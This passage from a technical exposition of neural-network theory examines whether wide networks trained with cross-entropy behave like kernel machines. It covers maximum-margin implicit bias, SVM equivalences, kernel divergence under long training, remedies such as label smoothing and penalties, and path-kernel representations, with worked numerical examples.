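As w grows, the examples with the smallest outputs dominate this sum. At w = (5, 0), the outputs for (1, 0) and (3, 1) are 5 and 15, so the coefficient of (1, 0) in the sum is e^10, or about 22,000, times that of (3, 1). Over a long run, w becomes a positive combination of the examples with the smallest outputs, which is the condition that characterises the SVM solution.

For almost all datasets, the distance between the direction of w and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the training time. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t. In the example, w comes within one degree of (1, 0) only at about t = 1,000,000, when the loss is already about 10⁻⁶. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence can explain why a classifier may keep improving long after it has stopped making errors on the training set.

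When many linear predictors fit the data, gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, finds the w with the smallest norm that fits the labels exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this with separable classification, where the maximum-margin solution is selected instead, but only the direction of w can converge because there is no finite minimiser. Standard bounds on the error at new inputs improve with the margin, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this connection to explain why the selected direction can generalise well.

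The result depends on how the loss behaves far from the decision boundary. Soudry and colleagues require the loss's derivative to fall off exponentially, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) found that gradient descent also converges to the maximum margin fastest with such losses.

A model with a fixed kernel and a finite number of features is linear in those features, so the theorem applies to it too. A linearised network that can fit its training data would converge in direction to the SVM with its initial tangent kernel. The network's initial output f_0, which stays in the final formula under the squared loss, would make up an ever smaller share of the prediction. But an actual wide network may not stay close to its linearisation over such long training.

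### Penalties and support vector machines

A penalty on the size of the parameters stops the outputs from growing forever, and it also leads to a simple formula for the weights. Add (λ/2)|w|² to the total loss of the linear model. The penalty pulls w towards zero at the rate λw, and training stops when this pull balances the push from the examples. At that point

a_i = −(1/λ) · ∂ℓ/∂f(x_i),

with the derivative taken at the final output. The history of training no longer matters. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, derive the same weights for linearised networks with several logits. Their penalty applies to the distance from the initial parameters, so the initial output remains as an added term.

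With λ = 1, the two training examples from above give:

| Loss | Derivative for label +1 | Final weights | Final outputs at (1, 0) and (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, ½(f − 1)² | f − 1 | (0.62, −0.08) | 0.38 and 1.08 |
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−f)) | −1/(1 + exp(f)) | (0.34, 0.11) | 0.67 and 2.10 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − f) | −1 below f = 1, 0 above | (1, 0) | 1 and 3 |

The squared loss still pushes the second output down, because 1.08 is above the label. The hinge loss gives zero weight to every example whose output is beyond 1. Where the output is exactly 1, the slope of the loss jumps from −1 to 0, and the weight can take any value between 0 and 1/λ. A soft-margin SVM, which allows some violations of the margin, by definition minimises the hinge loss plus this penalty.

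Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, extended this correspondence to wide networks. They add a penalty on the weights of the output layer to the hinge loss. The penalty contributes a term −λf(x) to the evolution equation, and the hinge loss contributes the usual sum over examples with the tangent kernel. A soft-margin SVM trained by gradient flow obeys an equation of the same form. If the tangent kernel stays fixed and the initial outputs agree, the two equations are identical, so the network and the SVM make the same predictions throughout training. Other losses lead to other known methods:

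| Loss | Penalty | Equivalent method with the NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | None | Kernel regression |
| Squared | λ > 0 | Kernel ridge regression |
| Logistic | λ > 0 | Regularised kernel logistic regression |
| Hinge | λ > 0 | Soft-margin SVM |
| Hinge | λ shrinking to 0 | Hard-margin SVM |

At finite width m, Chen and colleagues bound the difference between a network and its kernel machine by a quantity proportional to ln m/(λ√m). The bound shrinks with width but grows as the penalty weakens, so it gives no guarantee for training without a penalty. They also compared an SVM with a three-layer ReLU network of width 10,000 on 128 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. Their outputs and hinge losses followed nearly the same curves, and wider networks matched the SVM more closely.

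The same paper shows how the choice of weights can affect robustness even when the kernel stays the same. Using the NTK of a network with one hidden layer, Chen and colleagues computed how much every pixel of a digit could change while the predicted class was guaranteed to stay the same. An SVM and kernel regression without a penalty both classified 99.95% of the test digits correctly, but the average guaranteed change was about 0.008 for the SVM and 0.00003 for kernel regression, a factor of 244. The penalty accounts for part of this difference, since ridge regression with a very strong penalty reached 0.02 at an accuracy of 99.86%. These figures are lower bounds on robustness, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

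The loss would affect the network's ideal output even with unlimited data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* that if η is the true probability that an input belongs to the class +1, the ideal output is 2η − 1 for the squared loss, the sign of 2η − 1 for the hinge loss, and log(η/(1 − η)) for cross-entropy. At η = 0.9 these are 0.8, 1 and 2.2, and at η = 0.6 they are 0.2, 1 and 0.41. All three lead to the same class, but the hinge loss gives the same output whether that class is likely or nearly certain, so its output does not reliably estimate the probability.

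### A network whose kernel depends on the loss

To see the effect on the kernel, put one more parameter in front of the linear model:

f(x) = a (w · x).

This is a linear network with two layers and a single hidden neuron. Its derivative with respect to a is w · x, and its derivative with respect to w is ax, so its tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (w · x)(w · x′) + a² (x · x′).

The second term is the fixed kernel from before, multiplied by a number. The first term raises the similarity of two inputs if w gives them outputs of the same sign, and lowers it if the signs differ. Training changes the direction of w, which changes the similarities.

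We train this network on the same two examples, starting from small parameters with a > 0 and a² = |w|² for which the loss is already below its value at zero parameters. Under gradient flow, a² and |w|² both change at the rate −2 Σ_i f(x_i) · ∂ℓ/∂f(x_i), so they stay equal. The loss never increases, so the parameters cannot reach zero, where training would stop.

With the squared loss, the network must end with both outputs equal to 1, so aw = (1, −2). The length of this vector is √5, and since a = |w|, it is also a². The final kernel is therefore

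Θ(x, x′) = (v · x)(v · x′)/√5 + √5 (x · x′), with v = (1, −2).

For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), this gives −2/√5. Their self-similarities are 6/√5 and 9/√5. Dividing −2/√5 by the square root of the product of the self-similarities gives a normalised similarity of −2/√54, or about −0.27.

With the logistic loss, w turns towards (1, 0) while both a and |w| grow without limit. The kernel grows too, but its proportions approach those of

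x_(1) x′_(1) + x · x′,

where x_(1) is the first coordinate of x. The similarity of (1, 0) and (0, 1) under this kernel is 0.

| Start | Loss | Final predictor aw | Normalised similarity of (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, a = \|w\| | Squared | (1, −2) | −0.27 |
| Small, a = \|w\| | Logistic | Direction (1, 0) | Approaches 0 |
| a = 100, w = (0, 0) | Squared | (1, −2) | −0.00000002 |

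If the initial weights are tiny, both losses first turn w towards (4, 1), the sum of the two inputs, because they weight both examples equally while the outputs are near zero. The similarity is then about 0.16 in both runs. The runs separate once the output at (3, 1) has grown, because the squared loss then starts to lower this output, while the logistic loss only stops raising it. After that, the similarity under the logistic loss falls slowly, to about 0.04 at t = 10⁶ and 0.03 at t = 10¹².

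The last row of the table shows lazy training in the same network. Because a starts at 100, w has to move only about 0.02 to fit the labels, and the term with w hardly contributes to the kernel. The loss can therefore influence only the weights.

In this small example, the change in the kernel does not affect the predictor that training reaches under the squared loss or the direction it reaches under the logistic loss. Under the squared loss, the predictor could not differ, because the two examples determine both coordinates of aw. The different kernels would matter if training continued on new data. In the network trained with the squared loss, a small step that raises the output at (1, 0) by 0.03 lowers the output at (0, 1) by 0.01. In the limit of the logistic run, the same kind of step would leave the output at (0, 1) unchanged.

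### Margins when the kernel moves

The logistic result in the example rests on two theorems. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) study linear networks of any depth on linearly separable data. If the initial loss is no higher than the loss with all weights at zero, and the initial gradient is nonzero, gradient flow drives the logistic loss to zero and aligns the layers, so that each passes on essentially a single direction. Ji and Telgarsky also prove that the whole network converges in direction to the maximum-margin predictor, but their proof assumes that the support vectors span the same space as the data. The example does not meet this condition, because its only support vector is (1, 0).

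*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) fills the gap with a more general theorem about networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when all parameters are multiplied by a positive number c. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers, and so does the example, with L = 2. The theorem concerns the problem of finding the shortest parameter vector θ that gives every training example an output of at least 1 in the direction of its label. Once the logistic loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies all examples correctly, any direction that θ/|θ| approaches during training satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem.

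In the example, these conditions require w to be a combination of (1, 0) and (3, 1) with no negative weights, where only examples with an output of exactly 1 can have a nonzero weight. Using both examples would give w = (1, −2), which needs a negative weight. Using only (3, 1) would give an output of 0.3 at (1, 0), which is too small, so only the direction (1, 0) remains. In larger networks, many directions may satisfy the conditions, and some may not have the largest possible margin.

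Lyu and Li also show that any direction a smooth network's parameters approach is the maximum-margin solution for an SVM whose kernel is the network's tangent kernel at that direction. A fixed-kernel classifier solves the same type of problem with a kernel known before training, whereas here the loss helps determine both the kernel and the weights.

This process is slow, which limits what it can explain about ordinary training runs. The length of θ grows only as (log t)^(1/L), so the similarity in the example takes a long time to approach zero. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate, the margin (measured relative to the size of the parameters) was still increasing slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. The margin grew much faster when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

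In nonlinear networks, changes in the kernel during training can also affect the final predictions. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, compared two versions of a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons on simple two-dimensional data. Freezing each neuron's activation pattern gave the maximum-margin predictor of the NTK. Without freezing, the decision surface kept changing after the network had classified every example correctly, and it ended far from that predictor. This is only one example on synthetic data, but it shows that great width alone does not ensure that training maximises the NTK's margin. They also prove that the parameters of such networks converge to a single direction under the logistic loss, so the surface eventually stops changing shape.

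### How the optimiser changes the kernel

All of these results assume plain gradient descent. Many optimisers rescale the gradient before taking a step, which in continuous time means

dθ/dt = −P ∇L(θ),

where P is a positive semi-definite matrix. The chain rule then gives the same evolution equation as before, except that the kernel becomes

Θ_P(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · P ∇f(x′).

Suppose the linear model trains with the squared loss on the single example (3, 1) with label 1. Plain gradient flow from zero ends at w = (0.3, 0.1). If the optimiser moves the second parameter four times as fast for the same gradient, the kernel is x_(1) x′_(1) + 4 x_(2) x′_(2), and training ends at about (0.23, 0.31). The prediction at (0, 1) rises from 0.1 to about 0.31, although the model, data and loss are the same. Momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones, has a milder effect because, with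 a fixed tangent kernel, it changes the weights but not the kernel.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient, so P depends on the gradients and therefore on the loss. The effective kernel can then change during training even in a linear model, whose tangent kernel is constant. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, unlike gradient descent, does not tend towards the maximum-margin direction. Coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time, maximises the margin relative to the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, instead of their Euclidean length, when its steps are small. On the single example (3, 1), gradient descent on the logistic loss moves w in the direction (3, 1). Coordinate descent moves it in the direction (1, 0), because the first parameter always has the larger gradient and is therefore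 the only one changed. Optimisers that use only the sign of each gradient entry require a different form of kernel.

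## Does the kernel stay fixed under cross-entropy training?

A wide network's kernel stays nearly fixed under cross-entropy if training lasts for a limited time, but not if it continues forever. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy training keeps increasing the magnitude of the logits, so the parameters eventually leave any region in which the network is nearly linear.

### A logit that never stops growing

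Suppose the tangent kernel is constant and equal to 1, and a network trains on a single example from an initial output of zero. With the squared loss and label 1, the output follows df/dt = 1 − f, so f = 1 − e^(−t). The magnitude of the loss derivative with respect to the output is e^(−t), which integrates to only 1 over infinite time.

With the logistic loss and label +1, the equation is df/dt = 1/(1 + e^f). Multiplying by 1 + e^f and integrating gives

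f + e^f = t + 1.

The logit is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Because the kernel is 1, the logit equals the integral of the pushes so far, which must stay bounded for the kernel to stay fixed. This integral is bounded up to any given time but grows without limit as training continues.

The network f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i u_i w_i x, which served as an example of lazy training, shows what this does to a kernel that can move. When its output at x = 1 reaches f, its tangent kernel has grown by the factor √(1 + f²/m), whatever the loss. The squared loss with label 4 stops the output at 4, while the logistic loss lets it rise forever:

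| Loss and training time | Kernel growth, m = 100 | Kernel growth, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, any length | At most 1.08 | At most 1.0008 |
| Logistic, t = 10³ | 1.27 | 1.003 |
| Logistic, t = 10⁶ | 1.81 | 1.010 |
| Logistic, t = 10¹² | 3.11 | 1.04 |

At width m = 10,000, the kernel grows by 10% only when the logit reaches 46, at about t = 4 × 10¹⁹. Any run of realistic length at this width would look lazy, but with enough training the kernel grows without bound, whatever the width.

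The two losses also differ in how far they move the parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network with a linear output is nearly linear within any fixed distance of its starting point. Training with the squared loss stays within such a distance. Training with cross-entropy can drive the logits to infinity only by moving the parameters infinitely far, so it eventually leaves every such region if it continues to fit the data.

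### How much width a limited run needs

In the single-example calculation, the total push grows only as the logarithm of the training time, so the width needed to keep the kernel fixed should also grow slowly. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. The output weights stay fixed at 1 or −1, and gradient descent trains the hidden weights on the logistic loss, averaged over n examples with inputs of length 1.

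Their main assumption is that the features of the NTK separate the two classes with some margin γ > 0, which is always true if no two inputs are parallel. Let ε be the target for the training loss, and let

λ = (4/γ) · (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)).

If the width m is at least 4096λ²/γ⁶ and the learning rate η is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the average loss over the first 2λ²/(ηε) steps is at most ε. During these steps, no neuron's weight vector moves farther than 4λ/(γ√m) from its starting point.

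The number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε, but the required width grows only as the square of ln(1/ε). The proof sums the sizes of the loss derivatives over all steps and shows that the total depends on ε only through ln(1/ε). An earlier analysis by Nitanda and Suzuki had an extra factor of √t in its bound on this total and required about 1/ε² neurons.

The required widths are very large in absolute terms. The margin γ, as the paper defines it, is at most 1/2. Even at that value, 1,000 examples with ε = δ = 0.01 require about two billion neurons and 1.6 million steps at η = 1. Reducing ε to 0.0001 multiplies the number of steps by 200 but only doubles the width. At these widths, each neuron's weights can move by at most 1/64, so at most about 1.2% of the neurons can switch on or off for a given training input. The kernel hardly changes, because it depends on the hidden weights only through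 which neurons are active.

These widths are sufficient, but much smaller ones may also work. They also depend heavily on the data, because the formula contains 1/γ⁸ once λ is written out. With random labels γ can fall to about 1/√n, while a strong relationship between inputs and labels can keep it much larger. Ji and Telgarsky show that some polynomial dependence on 1/γ is unavoidable in an argument based on the initial tangent features.

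### What happens if training never stops

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, consider the opposite case, in which the width is fixed and the training time goes to infinity. They study fully connected and residual ReLU networks with one logit, trained by gradient flow on two classes. Let λ_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK's Gram matrix on the n training inputs. Their theorem states that for some pair of inputs, the largest gap between the tangent kernel and the NTK over the whole of training is at least

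λ_0/(2n²).

This lower bound does not depend on the width, but under the squared loss the largest gap over all time shrinks to zero as the network widens, which is called uniform convergence.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that every entry of the tangent kernel's Gram matrix stays within λ_0/(2n²) of its NTK value forever. The matrix has n² entries, so the combined difference is at most λ_0/2, and the smallest eigenvalue can never fall below λ_0/2. Let u_i be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class on example i, which is also the size of the loss derivative. The loss must then fall at a rate of at least

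(λ_0/2) Σ_i u_i².

If the loss levelled off above zero, at least one u_i would always exceed some positive value. The loss would then keep falling at or above some fixed positive rate and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The loss must therefore approach zero, which requires every training logit to go to infinity in the direction of its label.

A network with finitely many neurons can produce an unbounded logit only if an activation in the last hidden layer or the output weight of an active neuron grows without bound. The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is the activation it multiplies, and the derivative with respect to an active neuron's bias is proportional to that neuron's output weight. The tangent kernel of an input with itself is the sum of the squared derivatives with respect to every parameter, so it grows without bound for some training input.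 This contradicts the assumption that the kernel stays close to the NTK.

A revised version of the paper, *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025), sketches the middle step with the function Σ_i ln(1 − u_i), which it describes as nonnegative and decreasing. The sketch omits a minus sign that the appendix includes. Since 1 − u_i is the probability of the correct class, −Σ_i ln(1 − u_i) is the cross-entropy loss. The argument also covers any other convex loss that keeps falling as an output moves towards its label, but not the hinge loss, whose derivative is zero beyond the margin.

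### What the divergence theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out uniform convergence over infinite time, but the gap it guarantees may be tiny. The smallest eigenvalue of a Gram matrix can't exceed the average of its diagonal, so with 1,000 examples the bound is at most one two-millionth of the average similarity of an input with itself. In the published version, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is small for large n, but maintain that it still makes a kernel approximation difficult. The bound alone does not support this, because a change of that size in one entry of the Gram matrix would change the weights of kernel regression by at most about one part in two million.

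The theorem also does not prove that the kernel goes to infinity. The proof derives unbounded growth from the assumption that the kernel stays near the NTK, and that assumption is false. In a real run, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue could instead fall towards zero, allowing the loss to level off. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel diverges and, if so, how fast.

For ReLU networks without biases, the growth rate follows from Lyu and Li's results on margins. Once such a network with L layers classifies all its training examples correctly, the length of its parameter vector grows as (log t)^(1/L). Multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the tangent kernel by c^(2L−2), so the kernel on the training inputs grows as (log t)^(2−2/L). With four layers, the kernel becomes about 2.8 times as large each time log t doubles, as it does from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000. The networks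 in the divergence theorem have biases, so this calculation does not establish their growth rate.

The kernel can grow without the network learning new features. If all the entries grow by the same factor, the relative similarities stay the same and training only speeds up. The theorem does not show whether the proportions change. In the two-dimensional experiment described earlier, a wide network's decision surface ended far from the NTK's maximum-margin predictor, which is more direct evidence that the proportions can change.

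Yu and colleagues conclude that NTK theory "is not applicable" to classification with cross-entropy, which is much broader than what they prove. A wide enough network keeps its kernel close to the NTK for any fixed training time, but the approximation breaks at any fixed width if training runs long enough. These statements are compatible because they take the limits of width and training time in a different order. In the published version, Yu and colleagues describe the work of Ji and Telgarsky as showing that the NTK regime holds over a fixed time. In the revised abstract, they restrict the failure to "overtraining", where training time approaches infinity, but still conclude that the theory does not apply.

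Their experiments are more informative about runs of practical length. One used six evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating labels, and a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. Over 10,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs at all six points kept moving away from zero, and the kernel between one of the points and the rest of the circle changed substantially. In the other, a four-layer network of width 500 learned to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. The kernel values at three selected points kept growing over 100,000 passes at a learning rate of 0.5.

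The kernel can therefore move noticeably within a finite run at these widths. But each experiment followed training at only one width, so the results do not show how quickly the movement shrinks in wider networks.

### How to keep the logits finite

The divergence depends on the fact that no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1. Plenk and colleagues show that a wide classifier's logit kernel stays nearly constant for all time if the training problem has a finite solution, and they obtain such a solution in two ways.

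One is to pull the parameters towards their initial values θ_0 by minimising

L(θ) + (β/2)|θ − θ_0|², with β > 0.

The other is to give every class a positive target probability on every training example. Label smoothing does this by replacing targets of 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.9 and 0.1.

Both changes stop the logit in the single-example calculation with a constant kernel of 1:

| Training | Rate of change of the logit | Logit at t = 1,000 | Logit at t = 1,000,000 |
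|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 1/(1 + e^f) | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Target probability 0.9 | 0.9 − 1/(1 + e^(−f)) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary label, β = 0.01 | 1/(1 + e^f) − 0.01f | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With label smoothing, the loss derivative falls to zero as the predicted probability reaches 0.9, so its integral stays bounded. With the penalty, the loss derivative stays at about 0.03, so its integral grows without bound. The parameters still stop moving, because the penalty's pull towards their initial values balances the loss gradient. A bounded integral is therefore sufficient for a fixed kernel, but not necessary.

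The general theorem covers other losses too. If β > 0, the loss must be convex in the logits, and its gradient with respect to them must be bounded wherever the loss is no higher than at the start. Cross-entropy meets both conditions with any targets. For a nonconvex loss, the penalty can create several stationary points. Plenk and colleagues give an example with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and target probabilities. With β = 0.01, a target of 0.5 and an initial logit of 5.5, the penalised loss is lowest at a logit of about 5.24, where the predicted probability is still above 0.99. It has another local minimum at a logit near 0.98.

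If β = 0, the loss must curve strictly upwards in every direction of logit space, and its squared gradient norm must stay between two positive multiples of the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value. The lower bound prevents the loss from flattening out before it reaches its minimum. Ordinary one-hot labels violate this bound. If the model gives the wrong class a small probability u, the loss is about u but the squared gradient norm is only of order u², so the ratio of squared gradient norm to loss falls to zero as u does. Giving every class a positive target probability prevents this.

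Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so cross-entropy has no curvature in that direction. Plenk and colleagues handle this by fixing one logit at zero. Without that restriction, they prove the result for the logits minus their average, which still determine the probabilities.

Under either set of conditions, a network of width n stays within

C (log n)^c / √n

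of its linearisation throughout training, with high probability over the random initialisation. The bound holds for all inputs in a bounded region and for all times. The constant c depends only on the architecture, while C also depends on the loss and the data. Apart from the logarithm, making the network four times as wide halves the possible error.

The penalty adds curvature β to the loss in every direction of parameter space. The network's nonlinearity can contribute negative curvature, but this shrinks with width n as (log n)^c/√n. In a wide enough network, the total curvature along the training path is therefore at least β/2. The gradient then shrinks exponentially during training, so the parameters move a finite distance that does not grow with width.

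### The predictor that training reaches

The linearised network's final outputs on the training inputs X satisfy a system of equations. For a list of logits z, let ∇C(z) be the corresponding list of loss derivatives, and define

Φ(z) = Θ(X, X) ∇C(z) + βz.

The final logits are the solution of Φ(z) = β f_0(X), where f_0 is the network's initial output. The prediction at a new input x is then

f(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (z − f_0(X)).

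For cross-entropy with a penalty, these equations are nonlinear and must usually be solved numerically. In the single-example case with β = 0.01, the solution is z = 3.4, and a new input with similarity 0.5 to the training input gets a logit of 1.7.

Plenk and colleagues use these formulas to predict how a network's final outputs vary with its random initialisation. They draw initial outputs from the Gaussian process of the untrained network and solve for the final outputs, without training a network each time. On a one-dimensional problem with three classes, the predicted distribution closely matched that of networks trained from different initialisations.

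Without a penalty, and if the Gram matrix is invertible, training ends only when the predicted probabilities equal the targets on every example. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the final logits are 2.2 and −2.2. The lazy network ends at the same predictor as one trained with the squared loss on the labels 2.2 and −2.2.

Label smoothing can therefore change the predictions as well as keep the kernel fixed. In the linear model from earlier, with the two training inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1), a target probability of 0.9 requires a logit of 2.2 on both examples, and only w = 2.2 · (1, −2) achieves this. With label smoothing, the logistic loss leads to the same direction as the squared loss instead of the maximum-margin direction (1, 0). A penalty with ordinary labels does not have this effect.

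### The kernel before and after the softmax

These results all concern the kernel of the logits. Even with label smoothing or a penalty, the kernel of the softmax probabilities still changes during training, because it depends on the slope of the softmax, which also changes.

If training with ordinary labels continues indefinitely, the logit kernel can grow while the probability kernel shrinks. In the network above with m pairs of parameters, the logit kernel grows roughly in proportion to log t. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit shrinks approximately as 1/t, much faster than the logit kernel grows, so the probability kernel goes to zero.

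Plenk and colleagues repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison on a similar dataset and also found that only the logit kernel stayed constant. Although the probability kernel changes, one can still predict the probabilities by linearising the logits and applying the ordinary softmax to them. The error in the predicted probabilities is at most half the error in the logits, because softmax outputs change by at most half as much as the inputs.

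### How close these conditions are to practice

To test both remedies, Plenk and colleagues trained a four-layer network to separate odd from even MNIST digits, as Yu and colleagues had done. They tracked the tangent kernel of three inputs, each with itself:

| Training | Behaviour of the logit kernel |
|---|---|
| Ordinary labels, no penalty | Diverged |
| Label smoothing, no penalty | Settled, but moved noticeably from its initial value |
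| Penalty with β = 0.01 | Stayed almost constant |

Label smoothing guarantees a finite solution, but the network may need to be extremely wide for its kernel to stay fixed during training. Plenk and colleagues attribute the kernel's movement to the constant μ in a lower bound on the gradient, because the required width grows as μ shrinks. For cross-entropy, their proof only guarantees that 2μ is at least e^(−K/p), where K is a bound on the initial total loss and p is the smallest target probability. With 100 examples, initial logits of zero and a smallest target of 0.1, this bound is 2^(−1000), or less than 10^(−300). The true constant along a typical training path may be far larger, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of the width that a label-smoothed classifier needs.

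The penalty gives a better guarantee, but that guarantee weakens quickly as β shrinks. For small β, the constant C in Plenk and colleagues' proof grows as 1/β³, so reducing β tenfold would require about a million times the width to keep the same bound on the error. The MNIST result suggests that this is much too pessimistic, because β = 0.01 kept the kernel almost fixed at a width they call relatively low.

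A greater difficulty is that practitioners normally use ordinary weight decay instead, which pulls the parameters towards zero and so erases the initial weights that determine the kernel. In the network with m pairs of parameters, weight decay of strength 0.01 multiplies every initial weight by e^(−0.01t). By t = 100 this alone has reduced the kernel to about 14% of its initial value, however wide the network is. Plenk and colleagues cite a result by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that gradient flow with ordinary weight decay drives an infinitely wide network's output to zero everywhere, so their own theorem does not extend to ordinary weight decay. The theorem also assumes gradient flow and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

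Positive target probabilities can come from label smoothing, which is an established technique, or from the data itself. If an input appears ten times, nine times with one label and once with the other, its total loss is ten times the loss for a target of 0.9. But the theorem requires every class to have positive probability on every input, which is a strong requirement when there are many classes and most inputs appear only once.

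A typical classifier trains for a limited time on ordinary labels, with weight decay or no penalty. Its logits therefore stay finite, so the finite-time results are the most relevant. Whether its kernel stays nearly fixed depends on how large the logits grow relative to a limit set by the width. In the network with m pairs, the kernel grows by 10% once the logit reaches 0.46√m, which is 4.6 for m = 100 and 46 for m = 10,000. No similarly simple threshold is known for deep networks, and in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the kernel was no longer nearly constant at widths of 500 and 2,000.

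## Can a finite trained network be written exactly as a kernel machine?

Any trained network f can be written exactly as a kernel machine if the kernel may be built from f itself. Define K(x, x′) = f(x) · f(x′), which is symmetric and positive semi-definite, and choose a training input x_1 with f(x_1) ≠ 0. Then f(x) = a_1 K(x, x_1) with the constant weight a_1 = 1/f(x_1). This representation is trivial and doesn't explain the network, because the kernel already contains it. A useful kernel would come from the training process, so that each term is one training example's contribution.

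Domingos proposed a way to write a trained network exactly as a kernel machine, but its weights depend on the new input. Later authors made the weights constant or dropped the assumption of infinitely small training steps, but gave up something else.

### The path kernel

Domingos starts from the evolution equation integrated over training. Its sum has one term per training example, −∫ Θ_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) dt, where g_i(t) is the loss derivative at x_i at time t. He defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel integrated over the same period:

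K_path(x, x′) = ∫ Θ_t(x, x′) dt.

The path kernel is symmetric and positive semi-definite because the tangent kernel has both properties at every moment. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), which adapts the idea to quantum machine learning, includes a proof. Domingos then multiplies and divides each term of the sum by the path kernel:

f_T(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_i a_i(x) K_path(x, x_i), with a_i(x) = −∫ Θ_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) dt / ∫ Θ_t(x, x_i) dt.

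The result has the form of a kernel machine with b = f_0(x), but it is not one in the strict sense because its weights and bias depend on the input x. The weight on x_i is an average of −g_i(t), weighted at each time t by the similarity of x and x_i at that time. x_i can therefore have different weights for two new inputs that resemble it at different times.

The weights do not vary in the two-parameter network f(x) = u · w · x, because all its similarities grow by the same factor. They do vary in the network f(x) = a (w · x), whose tangent kernel is (w · x)(w · x′) + a² (x · x′). Train it with the squared loss on the single example x_1 = (1, 0) with label 4, starting from a = 1 and w = (1, 1). The parameter a and the first coordinate of w stay equal throughout, and the second coordinate of w stays at 1. If r is the common value, the tangent kernel of x_1 with itself is 2r², but its tangent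 kernel with (0, 1) is only r. Stopping at r = 1.9, when the output at x_1 has risen from 1 to 3.61, gives:

| New input x | Change in output | Path kernel with x_1 | Weight on x_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.61 | 2.04 | 1.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.40 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.77 |

Throughout this run, −g_1 lies between 0.39 and 3, so an ordinary average of it would too. The weight for (−1, 3) is negative because the tangent kernel of that input with x_1 starts positive and ends negative, which makes the "average" meaningless. Near (−1, 3.18), training raises the output by about 0.25, but the path kernel is zero, so the division fails and no weight exists.

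*The Quantum Path Kernel* treats it as debatable whether such models form a wider class than kernel machines. Under the strict definition they do, and Chen and colleagues say they can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Domingos also uses his theorem to question whether deep networks discover new representations, but the algebra is not enough to settle this, because training shapes the path kernel.

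### Moving the loss into the kernel

Domingos mentions an alternative that makes every weight equal to −1. It leaves the loss derivative inside the integral, which gives the loss-weighted path kernel:

K_loss(x, x_i) = ∫ g_i(t) Θ_t(x, x_i) dt.

The weights no longer depend on x, but this function is not a kernel. It uses the loss derivative only at x_i, so exchanging the two inputs changes the result. For the linear model trained with the squared loss on (1, 0) and (3, 1), the tangent kernel between the two inputs is always 3. The weights were 7 and −2, so the loss derivatives integrate to −7 and 2. The loss-weighted value is therefore 3 · 2 = 6 in one order and 3 · (−7) = −21 in the other. The first input also has a similarity of −7 with itself, but a kernel's value for an input with itself can't be negative.

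Chen and colleagues separate the sign of the loss derivative from its size. They assume that the sign never changes during training for any example, which is true of the hinge and logistic losses. It can fail with the squared loss: in the linear model, the output at (3, 1) rises past its label of 1 and then falls back. With a penalty of strength λ on the output layer, their formula is

f_T(x) = e^(−λT) f_0(x) − Σ_i sign(g_i) ∫ e^(−λ(T − t)) |g_i(t)| Θ_t(x, x_i) dt.

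The weights are now 1 or −1, depending only on the label. Chen and colleagues use this simpler form to compute a bound on the network's error on new data. The penalty also makes the initial output fade as training continues.

The size of the loss derivative still depends on x_i and not on the other input, so the function inside the sum remains asymmetric. When the linear model trains with the logistic loss and no penalty, the function's value for the two inputs levels off at about 3 · 0.24 = 0.72 in one order and grows without limit in the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel is valid only while |g_i| is constant, as it is early in training with the hinge loss and an initial output of zero. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* and propose a different construction.

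### The exact path kernel

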